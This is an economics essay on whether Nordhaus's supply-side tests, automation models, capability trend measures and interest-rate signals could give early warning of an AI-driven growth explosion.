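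In Nordhaus's model, growth speeds up because information capital earns a rising share of income. If companies build so many data centres that each one earns little, information capital's share of the capital stock rises, but its share of income may not. Building the data centres adds to output whether or not they earn a profit. The building boom alone could produce three of the tracker's four mild readings: more information equipment, more electricity, and higher interest rates as companies compete for funds.

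Bontadini and colleagues treat the income share of AI capital as a main sign of how far AI has spread. In their basic equation, the ratio of AI capital's income to labour's income is proportional to wages divided by the cost of AI capital, raised to the power of the elasticity of substitution between the two minus one. If AI capital becomes half as expensive relative to wages, the income ratio rises by about 19% with an elasticity of 1.25. With an elasticity of 0.75, it falls by about 16%, even though firms are using more AI.

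National accounts do not yet show this ratio clearly because they have no separate category for AI and spread its value over software, computers and data. When a bank rents AI through the cloud, it records the fee as a running cost, and the income appears as profit in the software industry. A few companies also do most of the investing, so the totals may reflect their finances more than any change in how other businesses work.

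The closest available measure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' breakdown of capital input, which weights assets by how much they earn. In 2024 intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input, up from 1.4 points in 2019, with research and development accounting for the increase. Information equipment contributed 0.3 points in 2024, after its contribution had shrunk for two years in a row. The data ends before the largest part of the data-centre boom, so it shows only that information equipment's contribution was not growing as the boom began.

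### An elasticity close to 1

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the Australian economist Quiggin frames the matter as a question about demand. Computation is becoming much cheaper, and people are buying much more of it. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the two effects cancel out and total spending stays the same. Quiggin argues that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that IT's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he traces the analysis to his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book.

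Nordhaus's figures give this some support. Computation became 53% cheaper each year. With an elasticity of 1.25, spending on it would therefore have grown by about a fifth each year relative to all other spending. At that rate, a 2% share of the economy would have grown to more than half in little more than twenty years. But information equipment's share of private capital only doubled from 1960 to 2012. Taken at face value, that implies an elasticity of about 1.02. The true figure is probably higher, because much information equipment became cheaper far more slowly than raw computation. Nordhaus's own estimates from official equipment prices, given in the previous section, are above 1 for some periods and below 1 for others.

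The claim of a constant share fits equipment better than software, whose share has grown. The future elasticity may also differ from the past one, because AI gives computation new uses. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents, if they arrive, would let AI take over the economy. At present he finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected, and that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost, though he says nobody can tell for sure.

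### Which tests read differently now

None of Nordhaus's six supply-side results has changed sign. The tests for productivity growth, both overall and outside the IT industries, are still negative because growth has recovered from a weak decade without accelerating. The capital-output ratio test is also still negative, and the elasticity test is still ambiguous. The test for capital's share of income is still positive, with the share on much the same trend as before. The test for information capital's share is also still positive, and the share of information equipment, which was falling in his data after 1990, is rising again.

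## Could these tests give warning before a takeoff?

Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that an approaching singularity would "flash sufficient warning signals", and he says again in the 2021 journal version that his tests can give early warning. This is true in his model, where the elasticity of substitution is constant and the economy can reach runaway growth only after capital's share of income has risen for decades. Anyone tracking that share would see the takeoff coming. The claim is weaker for the actual economy, where a takeoff might follow another path or move faster than statisticians can publish the data.

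### When only a few human tasks remain

Nordhaus's elasticity estimates describe past technology, because they come from data for 1948–2014, when computers did some of what people do and needed people for the rest. AI that could do all human work would replace labour far more easily, but this could not be seen in those data. In an online forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter objected that the effect of crossing such a threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

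A small example shows how an economy could come close to full automation while every indicator stayed quiet. Suppose that all production requires a fixed list of tasks, every one of them essential, and that there are plenty of machines for the tasks machines can do. People then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and output is

Y = L/φ

where L is labour and φ is the share of tasks that only people can do. When φ falls from 1 to one half, each remaining task gets twice as much labour and output doubles.

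If labour stays constant and φ, the share of tasks that people do, falls by 2% a year, output grows by about 2% a year. People do 13% of the tasks after 100 years and less than 2% after 200, but growth stays at about the same rate. If a new AI system then took over all the remaining tasks at once, labour would no longer limit output, which could grow as fast as machines can build more machines. Until that moment, productivity growth would have been steady, an economist would have estimated an elasticity far below 1, and most income would have gone to labour because labour was scarce.

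Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach a similar result under milder assumptions. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but output does not need them in fixed proportions. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Growth settles at 2% a year, and capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Machine-made goods become so cheap that total spending on them stays modest, while the few remaining human tasks are still essential and expensive. The result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress and to be slow enough relative to investment. If automation is too fast, capital's share goes to 100%.

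Two further simulations by Aghion and colleagues are more awkward for Nordhaus's test of capital's share. In one, technology improves by 2% a year alongside automation, which proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth rises at an increasing rate throughout, so the share gives no warning, though they stress that this result depends on automation keeping to that exact pace. In the other, 30-year spells of automation alternate with 30-year spells without it. This can produce a high capital share together with slow growth, much like the US record that Nordhaus found. Capital's share can rise or fall in this simulation, depending on the parameters.

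Nordhaus's defenders can reply that machines are unlikely to take over the last tasks all at once. In the formula above, growth equals the rate at which φ shrinks. Suppose that each year machines take over 2% of the original list of tasks, instead of 2% of the tasks still left. Growth starts at 2% and doubles to 4% after 25 years, which is 25 years before full automation. It reaches 10% after 40 years and Nordhaus's 20% marker after 45, five years before machines take over the last task.

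Whether the tests give warning therefore depends on how automation proceeds near the end, which past data cannot show. The need to automate physical work is a reason to expect the last stage to be gradual. A single AI system might learn all the remaining office tasks within months, but replacing plumbers and nurses would also require building and installing many robots.

### Runaway growth without easy substitution

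Nordhaus's model produces runaway growth only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. *Data-Driven Automation* derives runaway growth without that condition. In its model, production generates data, which make machines better at the tasks they already do and able to take on new ones. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task, but the tasks can be poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity rises as machines take on more tasks, so an economist could measure a value below 1 while the economy was heading for runaway growth.

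The result holds even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. But it assumes that data never lose their value and that households keep investing part of output in new capital. Neither data nor capital produces the explosion alone. With a fixed capital stock, automation becomes very slow, and people keep doing many tasks because machines are too scarce to be worth using on them.

An explosion of this kind would still give some warning. In the paper's simplified model, output is proportional to capital, and the productivity of capital rises as a power of output. Without depreciation, the growth rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. An economy that starts at 2% growth reaches 4% halfway to the explosion and 20% when a tenth of the time is left. If a 1% rise in output raises the productivity of capital by 0.5%, the explosion comes after 100 years, and growth passes 20% ten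 years before it. Nordhaus's productivity test would detect this acceleration even if his elasticity test missed it.

National totals could still hide the early stages of a takeoff. The paper also considers an economy with a data-rich core, such as software, and a data-poor remainder. Strong feedback within the core makes capital more valuable there, which draws capital away from other sectors and delays their automation. The core could then change radically while productivity elsewhere barely changed.

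### How late would the markers come?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Capital's share of income rises from 40% today to 55%, still far below the 80% that marks the singularity in Nordhaus's simulation. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80% about seven years after growth reached 15%.

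The markers differ because the two models produce fast growth in different ways. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth is slow until capital earns most of the income. In the extreme scenario, a burst of automation raises output directly. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their model cannot generate a singularity because it omits some of the feedback between AI and research, so the 15% could be a spurt and does not show that growth would keep accelerating.

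A supporter of the tests could watch the speed of change instead of the 80% level. A 15-point fall in labour's share over four years would be hard to miss, since it is about eight times as fast as the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus measured after 2000. But almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so there would be at most three years' notice. Current data do not help much either. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted effects on the labour market so far are consistent with both a modest path, in which AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, and the very beginning of an extreme one.

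### Slow statistics and fast technology

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes total factor productivity once a year and later revises it, and AI changes a great deal in the year between releases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, a tenfold increase in a year. The length was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

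Capability measures are quicker, but even perfect ones might give little notice. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating AI progress from steady progress. In its model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. If progress is accelerating, each improvement also makes the next one arrive sooner on average, and this has been happening since the start of the record. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the normal pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

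The authors illustrate the result with parameters under which capability would become infinite after about 17 months if progress were perfectly smooth:

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed for a verdict | Average time until the verdict | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Up 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
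| Doubles | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Up tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give more warning because the observer sees many of them before much has changed. When improvements are small, making them one eighth as large only quadruples the number the observer must see to be confident, so the observer reaches a conclusion at a lower level of capability. If progress comes in a few big jumps, the explosion is nearly over by the time the observer can be confident.

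Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers have less information, since they see only model releases, papers and partial records of experiments, and do not know the normal pace in advance. Economic statistics would lag further because they reflect AI progress only once it affects production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish total factor productivity once or twice in 17 months.

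Delays in putting improvements to use could lengthen the warning. In a separate version of the model, any fixed delay stops capability from becoming infinite at a finite date, but the acceleration is still extreme. With a three-month delay, an AI system that had improved a hundredfold would reach a ten-thousandfold improvement about six months later.

### Why slow indicators might be enough

All this matters less if the economy cannot respond quickly to better AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, they could lose that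 bet in 2030.

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be a huge change. At 16.6% a year, it would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Standard growth theory permits such rates, and Moll and Imas say that a slightly extended textbook model can produce them. They argue that several conditions would all have to hold in practice:

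- automation must spread quickly through the whole economy;
- people must keep spending heavily on the things that machines make;
- firms must invest, and someone must buy the output;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
- AI must speed up technology itself by automating research.

The condition about spending is close to the mechanism in Aghion, Jones and Jones. If people spend most of their extra income on things machines cannot supply, such as personal care or land, those things hold back total growth however cheap everything else becomes. Runaway growth does not strictly require automated research, since Nordhaus's model has none, but it took about 70 years to arrive in his simulation. It is much more plausible that automated research is necessary for growth above 10% within 15 years.

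If Moll and Imas are right, rapid progress on METR's tasks would be a false alarm for anyone forecasting output, and Nordhaus's slower indicators would be the better guide. A rise in growth from about 2% to 4% or 5% would show up in the official figures and leave years to respond. Moll and Imas's list of conditions is less useful for estimating how far growth would fall short of a takeoff, because if one condition failed, growth could be 9% as easily as 4%.

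### Is slow growth evidence against an early takeoff?

Participants in a 2021 forum discussion disagreed about how much weight to give Nordhaus's results. One accepted them as evidence against an early singularity, because productivity was not speeding up and the other trends would take a century or more. Based on economic arguments alone, this participant put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still considered an early one meaningfully probable.

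The participant's main reason was that acceleration tends to come in long runs, so about 40 years of relative stagnation make further stagnation more likely. David Roodman's projection, based on a growth curve fitted to the long history of world output, did not allow for such runs. The participant thought that allowing for them would delay Roodman's projected takeoff by at least 20 to 40 years. Another participant denied that Nordhaus's approach was simply more detailed and trustworthy. It uses more economic theory, while Roodman's includes random shocks and makes fewer assumptions about the cause of growth.

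Extrapolating from a longer history can also fail. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues recalled this result a month before that date. By then, population growth had slowed because people were having fewer children.

That change in family size is also why some researchers distrust extrapolation from the last century. Tom Davidson makes this argument in his report on explosive growth for Coefficient Giving, as do Erdil and Besiroglu in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them.

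On this view, a century of steady growth is weak evidence about an economy with the loop, because the economy lacked the loop during that century. Davidson finds it reasonable to forecast continued steady growth, but not to rule out an explosion on that basis. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Slow growth today still shows that AI is not yet acting as extra labour on a large scale. This is evidence that a takeoff has not begun, but much weaker evidence that one won't start within a few years.

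### Signals from markets and investment

Long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) might give an earlier warning, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose watching them in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. These rates should rise when people expect to be much richer soon, which is why the Stanford tracker includes them. Under a common assumption about how people value extra consumption, each additional percentage point of expected yearly growth adds about one point to the real interest rate. If investors came to expect 10% growth instead of 2%, real rates would rise by about eight points, possibly years before productivity changed.

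Bond prices change every day and, unlike productivity figures, are not revised later. But interest rates can be high for reasons other than expected growth, including government borrowing and the data-centre boom. They would also rise if investors feared that AI would kill everyone, because people who don't expect to live long have less reason to save. A high rate alone therefore doesn't show whether investors fear extinction or hope for enormous growth.

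Wachter and Wachter (2026) look instead at what investment in AI implies about firms' expectations. A company that spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, and wants a 10% return, must expect them to bring in about $26 billion a year after running costs. Adding up these amounts across the industry gives a rough estimate of the income firms expect from AI. That income could come from growth in the whole economy, or from customers shifting their spending away from other businesses. A company may also invest because it sees a small chance of a very large payoff, or because it fears being left behind.

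Both methods measure beliefs, and investors can be wrong in either direction. Bond traders may give AI too little thought, in which case rates would stay low until the takeoff had begun. Firms can also be far too optimistic, as telecoms companies were in the late 1990s when they laid much more fibre-optic cable than customers would need for years. Their spending would have looked like a sign of a boom that did not come.
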